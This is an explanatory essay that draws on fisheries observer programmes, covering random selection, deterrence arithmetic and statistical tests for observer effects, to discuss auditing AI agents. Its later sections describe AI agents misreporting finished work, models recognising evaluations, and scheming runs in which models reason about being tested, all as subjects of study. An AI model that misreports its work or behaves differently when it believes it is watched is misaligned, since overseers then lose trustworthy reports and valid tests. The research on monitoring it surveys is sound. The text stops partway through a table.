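The 2011 version hid the result of the draw until 48 hours before sailing. Operators could cancel before then without penalty, because they didn't know which trips the system had picked. If they cancelled later, the system made an observer compulsory only on vessels whose coverage was already unacceptably low. Coverage became more even across vessels.

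In 2025, fifteen years after New England's first loophole, the National Marine Fisheries Service closed a similar one in Alaska. Operators there can log up to three trips in advance, and the system had let them change the order of selected and unselected trips. A skipper could therefore take the observer on the cleanest trip.

New England's system also corrects itself. With the maximum selection probability set at 1, the chance that it selects the next trip in a stratum is

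selection probability = 1 − realised coverage × (1 − target) / target

With a target of 25 per cent, the first trip is certain to be selected, and the chance of selection falls as coverage rises. The chance is 70 per cent when coverage is 10 per cent, 25 per cent when coverage reaches the target, and zero when coverage reaches 33 per cent. Palmer and colleagues let the administrator set a minimum chance of selection, because otherwise a skipper who knew that coverage in the stratum had reached 33 per cent could be sure of sailing unobserved.

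### How many trips an estimate needs

New England's older coverage targets came from scientists' requirement that discard estimates have a coefficient of variation of no more than 30 per cent. The coefficient of variation is the standard error divided by the estimate, so an estimate of 100 tonnes could have a standard error of up to 30 tonnes. That gives a 95 per cent range of roughly 41 to 159 tonnes, which is wide for enforcing a quota.

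The number of observed trips needed depends on how much discards vary from trip to trip. If their standard deviation is three times the average, about 100 trips will meet the target in a large fleet. If a species turns up rarely but in large amounts, the standard deviation might be ten times the average, and the sample would need about 1,100 trips. Halving the estimate's coefficient of variation takes four times as many trips.

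A coverage percentage therefore doesn't tell you how precise an estimate is. For the first species, 100 observed trips are 1 per cent of the trips in a fleet that makes 10,000. A fleet that makes 500 trips needs to observe about 83, or 17 per cent, for the same precision. Meeting a precision target also doesn't rule out bias, since a sample of unusually clean trips may look very precise.

In practice, the rate often depends on the budget. Alaska pays to monitor randomly sampled trips mainly with a 1.65 per cent fee on the value of landed fish, and the budget for 2026 was $4.75 million. The planned observer rate for boats using pots or hooks in the Gulf of Alaska fell from 13 per cent in 2024 to 6 per cent in 2025, then rose to 10 per cent in 2026.

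New England's targets have changed much more. Observers covered 29 per cent of groundfish trips in 2010 and 21 per cent in 2012, according to Palmer and colleagues. NOAA Fisheries (2018) set a target of 15 per cent. The Associated Press' *Feds boost New England fishing monitoring coverage to 100%* (2022) reported that the government approved a 100 per cent target in April 2022 to replace the yearly calculation. NOAA Fisheries (2023) confirmed a target of 90 per cent for 2023, and the target for 2026 is 100 per cent.

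The 2026 rates for the three regions are below. The Hawaii and American Samoa rates come from NOAA Fisheries' *2026 Observer Coverage Rate for the Hawai‘i Deep-Set Longline Fishery* (2025), which describes a planned move from observers to cameras.

| Fishery | Planned share of trips monitored, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Alaska, full-coverage vessels | 100% |
| Alaska, Bering Sea trawl with observers | 53% |
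| Alaska, Gulf pots and hooks with cameras | 17% |
| Alaska, Gulf pots and hooks with observers | 10% |
| Alaska, boats under 40 feet and jig gear | 0% |
| Hawaii, shallow-set longline | 100% |
| Hawaii, deep-set longline | 7% |
| American Samoa, longline | 10% |
| New England groundfish sectors | 100% (target) |

Averages can hide these differences. In Alaska, the agency expects to monitor 4,341 trips in 2026, about half of the total, but most of those are in fisheries with full coverage. In the strata where it selects trips at random for monitoring at sea, the overall rate is about 15 per cent. It also expects 1,416 trips by small boats and jig vessels, none of which can be assigned a monitor.

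"100 per cent" can also mean several things. Cameras and shore observers will cover all 951 expected pollock trips in the Gulf of Alaska, but the observers will take biological samples from only a third of the deliveries. New England vessels may choose cameras instead of a human monitor, according to the Federal Register's *Magnuson-Stevens Act Provisions; Fisheries of the Northeastern United States; Northeast Multispecies Fishery* (2026). The cameras run on every groundfish trip, but reviewers check the footage from only some trips.

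Monitoring can also fall short of the plan. In 2024 Alaska planned to monitor 74 per cent of trips by camera-equipped pot and hook vessels in the Bering Sea but monitored 49 per cent.

### What happens to the trips nobody checked

The regulator still needs a catch figure for every unmonitored trip. Most New England fishers belong to sectors, groups that share a quota. NOAA Fisheries' *Fishing Year 2026 Sectors* explains that the agency uses an observed trip's own discard rate and applies a rate calculated for the sector to unobserved trips. If observed trips discard 5 pounds for every 100 they keep, the agency might count 400 pounds of discards for an unobserved trip that landed 8,000 pounds.

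This gives a skipper on an unobserved trip little reason to discard less, because the charge is the same either way. NOAA Fisheries' *Sector Operations Plan, Contract, and Environmental Assessment Requirements* (2026) sets out a different rule for vessels with cameras. When nobody reviews a trip's footage, the agency adjusts the skipper's own discard figure according to how accurate that vessel's past reports were. If a skipper underreports on a reviewed trip, the agency may then raise the figures for later unreviewed trips.

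Greater coverage can also give fishers more quota. Managers had held back part of the sectors' quota in case catches were higher than recorded. NOAA Fisheries' *Fishing Year 2026 Catch Limits* says the agency removed this buffer for 2026 because of the 100 per cent coverage target. The extra quota gives fishers a reason other than fines to accept monitoring.

### Events too rare for the sample

Some of the most important events are rare, such as the capture of an endangered animal. Suppose one happens on 1 trip in 500 and observers join 300 random trips. The chance that they see at least one is

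1 − (499/500)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.45

So more often than not, the observers will see nothing. They would need about 1,500 trips to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing one.

If observers see no captures in 300 trips, captures could still happen on up to about 1 per cent of trips. At that rate, a sample of 300 trips would be empty about 5 per cent of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of trips gives a quick estimate of this limit. In a fleet that makes 5,000 trips a year, an empty sample is therefore compatible with anything from no captures to about 50. If observers notice only half of the captures, the limit doubles.

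In Alaska's Gulf stratum for pots and hooks, for example, observers plan to join 183 of 1,831 trips. If an event happened on 1 trip in 500, there would be about four a year, and the observers would have roughly a 30 per cent chance of seeing any. In most years the estimate would be zero, but in a year when they saw one, scaling up from 10 per cent coverage would give an estimate of ten. A regulator could combine several years of data, or monitor every trip where such an event would be most serious.

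### What replaces a fine for an AI agent

For an AI agent, something else has to replace *F* in the formula. There are at least three candidates, and they affect different parties.

Agarwal and colleagues treat the penalty as a training update. They say an agent has an "incentive" only in the sense that training makes a behaviour more likely. The deterrence condition still applies under this definition, with rewards in place of dollars. But if an audit misses certain kinds of false report, training still rewards those reports fully, however often the audit runs.

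They tested the idea on a small coding model with 7 billion parameters. One copy wrote a program or declined to answer, and another could challenge the program with a single test. After each round of training, a controller chose one of eight sets of rewards. Over 80 rounds, wrong programs fell from 62 per cent to 29 per cent of all responses, including refusals. With fixed rewards, the share stayed at about 60 per cent.

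The model improved partly by declining more often. On a separate set of 400 problems, it gave fewer wrong answers than a model trained with a simple fixed reward, but it also solved fewer problems. The main comparison used one training run per method, on a task where tests can determine who was right. That comparison shows that changing the rewards can help, but it doesn't show that a larger agent would report its work honestly.

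An operator can take away an agent's tools or require a person to approve its actions. Similarly, vessels in Alaska whose cameras produce poor data get a warning and a list of faults to fix, and those that don't improve can lose the right to use cameras and have to take observers instead. Such penalties work only if someone has time to impose them. Eighteen vessels were on the warning list for 2026, but none lost the right to use cameras because a government shutdown in late 2025 stopped the agency from finishing its analysis.

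A company that operates an agent can weigh a fine against its gains much as a skipper does, but its size makes misreporting easier to detect. Suppose an agent completes 10,000 tasks and misreports 1 per cent of them, and an audit uncovers half of the false reports it examines. Auditing 100 random tasks gives about a 39 per cent chance of finding at least one false report, and auditing 600 gives about 95 per cent. Auditing 6 per cent of tasks may therefore be enough to deter the company, provided it is penalised for the overall pattern and the penalty exceeds what it saves by tolerating the false reports.

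### What the audit-design papers add

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, derive almost the same deterrence condition for reports between AI agents, but add the cost of writing each report. The printed inequality has the two cost terms the wrong way round. Their own payoff equations imply that

chance of detection × (gain + penalty) ≥ gain + cost of an honest report − cost of a false one

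In the fishing example, if weighing the discards cost a crew $200 more than inventing a figure, the required audit rate would rise from 20 to 22 per cent. Honest reporting also takes extra work for an agent that must run a long test before it can truthfully say the test passed.

In one experiment, a trading agent built on GPT-4.1 sent proposals to a risk manager built on the same model. The trader attached up to four claims in a fixed format, such as whether the risk was within the limit, and the risk manager checked some of them at random. Few bad proposals got through at any audit rate, even with small audit budgets. But the risk manager also rejected unclear proposals that lacked the required claims, whether or not it ran an audit, so much of the benefit may have come from this rule rather than from the deterrent effect of audits.

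Das and colleagues ask which reports to audit when people claiming money might lie, such as welfare applicants who hide savings. Suppose an honest claim is worth $1,000, false claims could bring $2,000 or $3,000, and the penalty is $10,000. Auditing slightly more than 10 per cent of the $2,000 claims and 20 per cent of the $3,000 claims makes lying unprofitable, and the $1,000 claims need no audits. At exactly 10 or 20 per cent, lying and honesty pay the same, and Das and colleagues assume that people then do whatever is worst for the principal. An optimal policy may therefore not exist, but they give a fast method for getting as close to optimal as desired.

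An operator could apply the same principle by auditing reports of "finished, all tests pass" more often than reports of "I could not finish", because only the first kind earns a reward. The operator should still check some of the second kind to estimate how often they are wrong. If auditors check 2 per cent of those reports, each error they find represents about 50 errors among all reports of that kind.

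The proofs assume a very large number of small agents, each with private information drawn independently. They also assume that the principal keeps to the announced rates and that an audit always reveals a false report. The last assumption is doubtful for AI agents, since some logs won't contain enough information to establish what happened. Independence is also doubtful when all the agents run on the same model.

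### Why 300 runs may not count as 300 skippers

If auditors draw 300 tasks at random from an operator's complete list for March and find no false reports, the 1 per cent limit holds for March. Because the draw was random, this is true even if the same model did every task. The limit may not hold for April, when customers may bring different tasks, or if the 300 runs only repeat a few test scenarios.

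Different skippers make different mistakes, but copies of a model tend to make the same ones. Survey statisticians adjust for this kind of similarity with

effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

where *n* is the number of runs, *m* is the number in each scenario, and *ρ* is how strongly results within a scenario resemble each other, from 0 to 1. Suppose a company tests 10 scenarios 30 times each. With *ρ* at 0.2, the 300 runs tell it about as much as 44 independent ones, so finding no failures limits the rate only to around 7 per cent. If every run of a scenario always had the same result, there would be only 10 independent results.

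The similarity also helps, because a fault in one copy is probably in all of them and a single discovery can lead to a repair everywhere. A fisheries agency can't correct a thousand skippers by retraining one. But when an operator replaces the model, it is as if every skipper in the fleet had changed overnight, and the old sample may be of little use for judging the new model.

AI operators can avoid the problem that advance notice caused in New England. If the scaffolding logs the agent's actions on every task, auditors can select tasks at random after the work is finished, when neither the agent nor the operator can cancel a selected task. The pool they select from has to include tasks that the operator stopped or restarted, since those may be the ones that went wrong.

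## Testing whether fishing changes when an observer is aboard

Random selection can make monitored trips typical of the fleet, but skippers may fish differently once an observer is aboard. They might avoid grounds with a lot of bycatch, tow the net for less time or come home early. Fisheries scientists call this an observer effect. It matters because agencies use discard rates from observed trips to estimate discards on all the others. Vølstad and Fogarty describe it as the most difficult bias for observer programmes to address, and say the only way to assess it is to compare trips with and without observers.

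### Two effects that can cancel out

An observer effect is easy to confuse with a deployment effect, which comes from observing an unrepresentative set of trips. Suppose a fleet's large boats make 500 trips and land 3,000 pounds of fish on each, while its small boats make 500 trips and land 1,000 pounds on each. Observers join 150 of the large boats' trips but only 50 of the small boats', because few small boats have a spare bunk. The observed trips average 2,500 pounds and the unobserved trips 1,875. No crew fishes differently when observed, so the whole difference is a deployment effect.

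Suppose that every crew lands 25 per cent less when an observer is aboard, because it avoids its usual grounds. This observer effect would exactly cancel the deployment effect.

| Average landings (pounds) | With an observer | Without an observer |
|---|---|---|
| Large boats | 2,250 | 3,000 |
| Small boats | 750 | 1,000 |
| Whole fleet | 1,875 | 1,875 |

Anyone who looked only at the bottom row would conclude that observers make no difference.

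Skippers can have a financial reason to fish differently when an observer is aboard. Faunce and Barbeaux (2011) explain in *The frequency and quantity of Alaskan groundfish catcher-vessel landings* that observed trips in Alaska cost more than unobserved ones, and that managers used bycatch rates from observed trips to decide how much quota to deduct for unobserved ones. Suppose a group of vessels lands a million pounds on unobserved trips. If their observed trips discard 5 pounds for every 100 kept, managers deduct 50,000 pounds. If the crews lower the observed rate to 4 pounds by fishing grounds with less bycatch only when an observer is aboard, the deduction falls to 40,000 pounds, though the unobserved trips discard as much as before.

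Other changes are innocent. Duarte and Cadrin (2024), in *Review of methodologies for detecting an observer effect in commercial fisheries data*, give the example of a vessel that makes a shorter trip because carrying an observer raises its costs. If crews tend to discard more towards the end of a long trip, the observed discard rate will be too low.

Which estimates go wrong also depends on how crews change their behaviour. Duarte (2026), in *Beyond the observer's gaze*, compared several ways of estimating catch and discards. When crews responded to an observer only by throwing back a smaller share of the catch, estimates of total catch stayed fairly accurate but estimates of discards were too low. When crews changed their location or gear, both were biased.

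Nobody independently records the discards on an unobserved trip, so a test has to use data available for every trip, such as landings, trip length or revenue. Holland, Kerr and colleagues (2019), in *Peer Review Report for the Groundfish Plan Development Team Analyses*, point out that landings might rise with an observer aboard because the crew stops discarding illegally, or fall because the crew avoids places where it would catch unwanted species. If some crews respond one way and some the other, average landings may hardly change.

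### Comparing averages

The simplest method compares average landings on observed and unobserved trips. A t-test divides the difference between the averages by its standard error. By convention, the result is significant if chance alone would produce a difference at least that large less than 5 per cent of the time. Researchers can also compare how widely the landings vary, since crews that take fewer risks in front of an observer might have the same average but fewer trips with very large or very small landings.

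In 2005, Paul Rago and colleagues compared fishing trips with and without observers in the north-eastern United States. They used averages and standard deviations, looked at landings, trip length and where vessels fished, and found no significant differences. In 1997, Liggins and colleagues had used nearly the same method on a trawl fishery that catches many species, and found some significant differences.

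Duarte and Cadrin think both sets of results are hard to interpret. A deployment effect may explain some or all of a significant difference. Because these studies had so few observed trips, a non-significant result may mean that the observer effect was small, or that a deployment effect in the opposite direction hid it.

### Giving each vessel its own baseline

Faunce and Barbeaux dealt with differences between vessels by using a mixed-effects model. In the simplified form that Duarte and Cadrin tested, the model is

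log(landings) = fleet baseline + observer term + vessel term + random variation

The observer term applies only to observed trips. The vessel term adjusts the baseline for each vessel, so the model mostly compares a vessel's observed trips with its own unobserved ones. An observer term of −0.48, for example, means observed landings are *e*^−0.48 = 0.62 times unobserved landings, or 38 per cent lower.

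The researchers fit the model with and without the observer term and compare the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a score that improves with a better fit but includes a penalty for each extra term. They count an observer effect only if dropping the term worsens the score by more than 2 points. For a single term, this is about as strict as the usual 5 per cent significance test.

Changes to Alaska's database in 2008 let Faunce and Barbeaux compare the industry's landing reports for trips with and without observers. The observer programme was about 40 years old by then, but the evidence of bias had been mostly anecdotal. Within limits, skippers could decide when and where to carry an observer, and the split between observed and unobserved landings differed significantly from what even deployment would have produced. The study also found evidence of an observer effect in two of the five fisheries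 it examined. Duarte and Cadrin think the effects in those two were probably at least moderate, and that the other three may have had smaller effects that the model couldn't detect.

### Comparing neighbouring trips by the same vessel

A vessel's landings also depend on the season and on how many fish are around. To limit these effects, Hugues Benoît and Jacques Allard compared trips that the same vessel made close together in time, in a 2009 study of fisheries in Canada's Gulf of St Lawrence. The method, as Duarte and Cadrin applied it, has four steps.

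1. Find runs of three consecutive trips by one vessel in which the first and last had no observer. The middle trip may or may not have had one.
2. Choose the first or last trip at random and subtract its landings from those of the middle trip.
3. Divide the result by the vessel's average landings on unobserved trips, so that large and small vessels are comparable.
4. Compare the results for observed middle trips with the results for unobserved ones.

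Suppose a vessel averages 1,000 pounds on its unobserved trips and makes these two runs:

| Middle trip | First trip | Middle trip landings | Last trip | Middle minus first | Middle minus last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 1,000 | 700 | 900 | −30% | −20% |
| Unobserved | 1,100 | 950 | 1,050 | −15% | −10% |

The observed trip landed 20 or 30 per cent less than neighbouring trips. But in the second run, this vessel's landings dropped by 10 or 15 per cent with no observer aboard, so one run is weak evidence of an observer effect. If the typical difference across hundreds of pairs were −25 per cent for observed trips and zero for unobserved ones, an observer effect would be a much better explanation than chance.

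There are two ways to make the final comparison. One takes the median difference in each group and resamples the data 1,000 times to see how much the gap between the medians could vary. The other, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, compares the whole distributions and measures the largest gap between them. If 60 per cent of the observed pairs but only 40 per cent of the unobserved pairs show a drop of at least 10 per cent, for example, the gap at that point is 20 percentage points.

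Benoît and Allard found significant observer effects in all the fisheries they reported on, and that observers went disproportionately on trips with larger catches. Observers covered only about 6 per cent of trips. Duarte and Cadrin believe the true differences were probably larger than the published ones, because the median method tends to underestimate effects.

### How often the tests are right

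With real fishing data, nobody knows whether vessels fished differently when an observer was aboard, so researchers can't tell whether a test gave the right answer. Duarte and Cadrin therefore simulated a fleet of 100 vessels, using landings by New England trawlers as a guide. Each vessel had its own average landings, variation between trips, and chance of landing any groundfish.

They labelled between 5 and 85 per cent of the trips as observed, then reduced the landings on those trips by a fixed percentage, from zero to 50. In some simulations, every vessel had the same chance of carrying an observer. In others, the vessels with the largest landings had up to twice the target coverage and those with the smallest had almost none, or the reverse. They ran each combination 500 times.

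The table below gives the rate of false positives, which are significant results when no observer effect exists. The last column gives the smallest effect each test could detect in at least 75 per cent of simulations under the best conditions.

| Test | False positives, even deployment | False positives, uneven deployment | Smallest effect reliably detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| t-test | 2–13% | at least 75% | about 25% |
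| F-test | 2–7% | at least 75% | about 25% |
| Mixed model | 2–8% | 2–11% | about 22% |
| Three-trip, whole distribution | 1–7% | 2–8% | about 12% |
| Three-trip, median | 0–18% | 0–4% | about 12% |

The t-test and F-test therefore cannot identify an observer effect when observers are deployed unevenly. Their false positives reflect a real difference between observed trips and the rest, but an agency that took them as proof of changed behaviour would blame crews for a problem its own deployment caused.

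Uneven deployment can also make a large observer effect harder to find than a small one. When observers favoured high-landing vessels and covered 15 per cent of trips, the t-test gave a positive result in at least 97 per cent of simulations with a 10 per cent observer effect, but in fewer than 10 per cent of simulations with a 50 per cent effect. The larger reduction offset the observed vessels' high landings, as in the fleet of large and small boats above.

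The tests often missed small effects even when observers were deployed evenly. The t-test and mixed model detected a 10 per cent reduction in no more than a quarter of simulations. The three-trip tests detected it in 44 to 68 per cent of simulations when coverage was around 25 per cent, the rate at which they performed best.

But the three-trip tests fail at high coverage, because they can use an observed trip only if the trips just before and after it were unobserved. With random selection, the chance of this is (1 − coverage rate)², which is 56 per cent at 25 per cent coverage and 2 per cent at 85 per cent coverage. After further filtering, the tests used fewer than 1 per cent of the observed trips at the highest coverage rate, and an average of 9 of the 100 vessels remained.

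Estimates of the effect's size need as much caution as the test results. The t-test's 95 per cent ranges usually contained the true value when observers were deployed evenly, and the mixed model's usually did whether or not deployment was even, but these ranges were often too wide to be useful. The median method gave narrower ranges, but they often missed the true value because the method underestimated the effect.

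These results are probably optimistic because every simulated crew responded to observers in the same way. Some real crews may change how they fish on every observed trip, some only when their quota is nearly gone, and some never.

### One year of data, two conflicting answers

Duarte and Cadrin then ran the tests on actual groundfish landings by New England trawlers from April 2018 to March 2019, when observers covered 14.2 per cent of trips.

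| Test | Estimated difference on observed trips | 95% range | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| t-test | 15% higher | 5% lower to 34% higher | No |
| F-test | none given | none given | No |
| Mixed model | 38% lower | 51% to 21% lower | Yes |
| Three-trip, whole distribution | none given | none given | No |
| Three-trip, median | no difference | 4% lower to no difference | No |

Four of the five tests found no observer effect, but the five are not separate, equally reliable pieces of evidence. Duarte and Cadrin describe the F-test as a comparison of variances, but they used the statistic from analysis of variance, which compares averages. With two groups, this is almost the same test as the t-test. The result of the test of whole distributions depended on which neighbouring trips the software happened to select. When they repeated that test 500 times on the same data, 42 per cent of the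 runs were significant.

The mixed model's result is unlikely to be due to chance. When Duarte and Cadrin shuffled the observed and unobserved labels 500 times, the model never produced a result as strong as it did with the original labels.

Both effects together could explain why the t-test and the mixed model point in opposite directions. If observers sailed more often with high-landing vessels, observed trips could have higher average landings even though each vessel landed less than usual with an observer aboard. In simulations with this pattern and an observer effect of about 40 per cent, the t-test found no significant difference about half the time.

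The three-trip results are harder to explain, because both of those tests should nearly always detect an effect that large. Duarte and Cadrin suggest, as one possible explanation, that the vessels that changed their behaviour often carried observers on several trips in a row. The three-trip method drops most of those trips, so if the remaining vessels carried observers only occasionally and fished normally when they did, it would find little difference.

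The mixed model's estimate may also reflect empty trips, a possibility they don't discuss. Some trips land no groundfish, and zero has no logarithm, so they replaced each zero with about a thousandth of a pound. On a logarithmic scale, this is extremely far from a typical trip of around 1,100 pounds. The model could therefore give an estimate of 38 per cent if every observed trip landed 38 per cent less, or if only three or four more observed trips in every hundred landed no groundfish. Those extra empty trips would hardly affect the average or the median. Analysing empty trips separately would show which explanation is closer to the truth.

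### How the evidence reached New England's managers

The New England Fishery Management Council, which writes the region's fishing rules, had to decide how much monitoring to require when much of this was still unknown. In 2019 Chad Demarest, a member of its technical team for groundfish, applied the three-trip method to New England vessels. He compared eight measures, including trip length, kept catch, revenue and average fish price. He analysed trawlers and gillnet vessels separately, in one period before the sector system began in 2010 and three after it. He used only runs of trips that fell within 45 days.

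Many of the measures differed significantly between observed and unobserved trips, though not all did. Both types of vessel kept less fish when they had an observer. Holland and colleagues, the four scientists who reviewed the work in April 2019, praised the comparison of each vessel with itself but saw a problem with trip length. Observed trips seem to have been shorter, which could explain at least part of the drop in catch and revenue. (The summary of their review says that unobserved trips were shorter, but the detailed discussion implies the reverse.)

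Dividing the catch by the number of days doesn't fully solve this. Suppose a vessel catches 1,000 pounds per day of fishing and spends one day of each trip travelling. A five-day trip brings in 4,000 pounds, or 800 a day, and a four-day trip brings in 3,000 pounds, or 750 a day. The catch per day is 6 per cent lower on the shorter trip, although the crew fished in the same way. The reviewers suggested using satellite position data to separate fishing time from travelling time. They considered it very unlikely that shorter trips explained the whole difference between observed and unobserved trips, so regulators probably still had behaviour to worry about.

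Demarest also tested other measures but left some out, mainly because they showed no significant difference, which makes the published results look more consistent than they were. Eight measures, two types of gear and four periods already make 64 possible comparisons, about three of which would be significant by chance alone. But a mixture of significant and non-significant results doesn't rule out a steady effect. Duarte and Cadrin's simulations suggest that a constant 10 per cent reduction in landings could have produced the differences Demarest found in all four periods.

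The reviewers considered three other analyses alongside Demarest's.

- A model of discard incentives compared the price of a fish with the cost of landing it, mainly the cost of leasing quota. If cod sells for $2.50 a pound and the quota costs $3, a crew saves money by throwing the cod back. On average it paid to land every species, but on some trips it paid to discard, notably for cod and yellowtail flounder in certain years.
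- A statistical model used observed trips to predict the cod catch on unobserved ones. The predictions differed from the official figures, which suggested that some catch might have gone unreported.
- A comparison of how much of each species vessels landed, relative to their total catch or fishing effort, found possible differences between observed and unobserved trips. It included no test of statistical significance and assumed that deployment was even.

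Holland and colleagues concluded that the four analyses together showed an observer effect, and that the agency was probably underestimating discards on unobserved trips. They also said that the analyses couldn't yet quantify the problem. Their reading seems fair, although the analyses cover some of the same trips and so are not four independent confirmations.

### The argument over paying for full coverage

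The New England Fishery Management Council was already considering a change to its monitoring rules, known as Amendment 23, and had asked for public comments in 2017. Its *Amendment 23 to the Northeast Multispecies Fishery Management Plan* summarizes the replies. Nine people from the industry said it couldn't afford monitoring, and seven said cameras were too expensive. Many would accept monitoring if the government paid. Some fishers and environmental groups agreed that the existing system was unfair to small boats. No one from the industry supported high coverage, while three environmental groups wanted every groundfish trip monitored.

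Environmental groups replied that better data would make stock assessments more accurate and annual quotas less volatile. They suggested covering some of the cost with quota auctions, subsidies for camera equipment, and higher prices for fish with well-documented catches. A few people on both sides supported a smaller quota buffer in return for more monitoring. Two industry groups later wrote to the New England Fishery Management Council about sharing the costs, citing language that called for arrangements proportional to the fishery's value.

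The observer-effect studies strengthened the case for full coverage. The Gulf of Maine Research Institute included them in a presentation to the Council's groundfish committee on the effects of inaccurate catch data. The Conservation Law Foundation, an environmental group, argued in *Why We Need Monitoring on All New England Groundfish Trips* that treating observed trips as typical is like assuming that people drive the same way whether or not a police car is nearby.

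The Environmental Defense Fund pointed out that the Council had declined to require full monitoring in an earlier amendment, despite finding it more effective, and that 12 groundfish stocks were now overfished. The condition of those stocks is consistent with unreported catch but doesn't show that poor monitoring was the cause.

The objection about cost also had an economic reply. *Evaluating the Impact of Inaccurate Catch Information on New England Groundfish Management* (Kerr, Weston and colleagues, 2020) simulated what happens when managers underestimate the catch. CLF (2020) cited a draft of it as showing that a full count could lead to faster rebuilding of fish stocks and larger landings. CLF acknowledged that the draft didn't estimate how much catch was missing, so the size of the benefit was unknown. Larger future landings also wouldn't help a small-boat owner pay for an observer this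 year, so the question of who pays mattered as much as the evidence of bias.

In 2021 the Council amended its plan to raise the monitoring target to 100 per cent, using observers and cameras together. Actual coverage had ranged from 14 to 32 per cent from 2010 to 2019.

If every trip has a monitor, the agency no longer needs to know the size of the observer effect or assume that observed trips resemble unobserved ones. It also loses its comparison group, so it can no longer test whether monitoring changes how crews fish. Raising coverage only partway is riskier. Duarte and Cadrin imagine an agency that finds a 30 per cent effect at 30 per cent coverage, raises coverage to 70 per cent and repeats the three-trip median test. Because the test works badly at that rate, it may find nothing, and the agency may conclude that it has solved the problem even though crews still behave differently on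 unobserved trips.

Instead of monitoring every vessel, an agency can use a "reference fleet", a group of vessels that supply detailed data through cameras or research projects and have less reason to change their behaviour on observed trips. In her 2026 work, Duarte found that such a scheme needs careful design even when there is no observer effect. The agency has to decide whether vessels inside and outside the group should have the same observer coverage, and whether to estimate their discards separately.

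### A checklist for choosing a test

1. Decide what you need to know. A t-test is enough to find out whether observed trips differ from the others for any reason. To find out whether crews change their behaviour, compare each vessel with itself.
2. Choose a measure that exists for every trip, and write down beforehand which way you expect it to move. If trip length may change, separate fishing time from travelling time.
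3. Calculate coverage for each vessel. If it is uneven, don't use a t-test as evidence of an observer effect.
4. List the vessels that never carry observers, because a comparison within vessels says nothing about them. NMFS's *Observing unobserved fishing characteristics in the drift gillnet fishery for swordfish* (2021) describes a way to study such vessels by combining satellite positions with logbooks and landing records, then comparing features such as trip length, location and water depth.
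5. Match the test to the coverage rate. The three-trip tests work best at about 10 to 40 per cent and are unsuitable above 60 per cent. The mixed model works best at about 25 to 75 per cent. If observers cover only a few trips, neither a positive nor a negative result is reliable.
6. Consider how much landings vary. Large differences between vessels weaken the t-test, and large swings between one vessel's trips weaken the three-trip tests.
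7. Decide on the smallest effect that would matter, then add an effect of that size to simulated data from your own fleet. If the test usually misses it, a negative result on the real data tells you little.
8. Analyse trips with zero landings separately if the model uses logarithms.
9. Shuffle the observed and unobserved labels several hundred times to see what chance can produce. If the method chooses trips at random, repeat that step too and report how often the result is significant.
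10. Run more than one test if you can, and publish every measure you tried, including those that showed no difference.

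## Testing whether AI agents change when they think they are watched

Fisheries scientists have to look for an observer effect by comparing trips that also differ in weather, season and luck. A researcher testing an AI agent can run the same task twice and change only one sentence about monitoring. But the agent may work out that the task is artificial, a problem that doesn't arise with real fishing trips.

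Evaluation awareness means that an AI model can tell, or believes, that it is being tested. This is different from knowing about a monitor, because an operator can monitor real work and a researcher can run a test without mentioning monitoring. The two beliefs may have opposite effects. An agent that expects someone to review its work may take more care, while one that recognises a simulation may break a rule because its actions there can't harm anyone.

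### Three ways to measure evaluation awareness

The simplest method is to show a model the transcript of a task or conversation and ask whether it came from a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) did this in *EvalDetectBench* with 12 models and 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about a transcript, and the transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

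The results are AUROC scores, which measure the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more likely to be a test than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones. The first systematic study, by Joe Needham and colleagues in 2025, found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agents' tasks, but it used different transcripts and questions.

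A model can be good at ranking transcripts by how likely they are to be tests and still misclassify many of them. When Li and colleagues had six models judge real coding sessions, about half of the answers mistook the session for a test. An agent that behaves well only when it suspects a test would therefore also behave well on some real tasks.

Asking a model whether it is being tested introduces the idea of a test, so Li and colleagues treat the result as an upper limit on what the model would notice unprompted. That limit holds only if the model answers honestly, which nobody has tested. The choice of questions also matters, since a set that worked well for one model lowered the measured AUROC of others by up to 0.08.

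The second method is to look for remarks about a test in the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) describes such a search on tasks where agents chose between groups of tools. Fewer than one in a thousand passages of MiMo V2.5's reasoning mentioned a test. But those passages came from 8 of 273 episodes (3 per cent), so the rate depends heavily on whether you count passages or episodes. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), an AI judge flagged awareness of being tested in less than 5 per cent of transcripts in every condition for 11 of 15 models.

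Low rates could mean that models rarely notice a test, or that they notice and don't write it down. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) covers a search of 1,680 agent runs and describes the share of real cases found as unknown, partly because some reasoning was encrypted. The search also produced many false hits, such as an "evaluator" that was part of a ledger report.

Some of the 2025 tests that started this work gave much higher rates. Li and colleagues cite an Apollo Research finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about evaluations in up to a third of scheming runs, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals. They also cite Anthropic's finding that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it was being tested rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training.

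The third method is to examine the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while processing text. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built a detector, or "probe", for six openly available models. They reused 16 pairs of prompts from a 2025 study by Tim Tian Hua and colleagues. In each pair, the model was talking to a real user in one prompt and an evaluator in the other. They averaged the differences in activity within the pairs to get a direction, then scored new prompts by how far the activity lay along it.

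At each model's best processing layer, the probe separated ordinary chats from honesty-test questions with an AUROC above 0.7. Random directions did worse, so this result is unlikely to be a fluke. But the test questions also differ from the chats in subject and style, and the probe may partly detect those differences.

The probe's scores correlated only weakly with what the models wrote (below 0.19 on individual prompts), and at least 93.9 per cent of each model's outputs contained no sign of awareness. Reasoning that shows no awareness of a test is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't recognise one.

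Developers can use better tools to study internal activity in their own models. Anthropic, for example, has trained Claude to translate its internal activity into readable text. The company's latest system card, its published report on a model's tests, includes scores for evaluation awareness based on internal readouts. An investigator reviews each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. According to passages quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a score of 6 or more means the readouts connect the awareness to a concrete choice.

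| Model | Test | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
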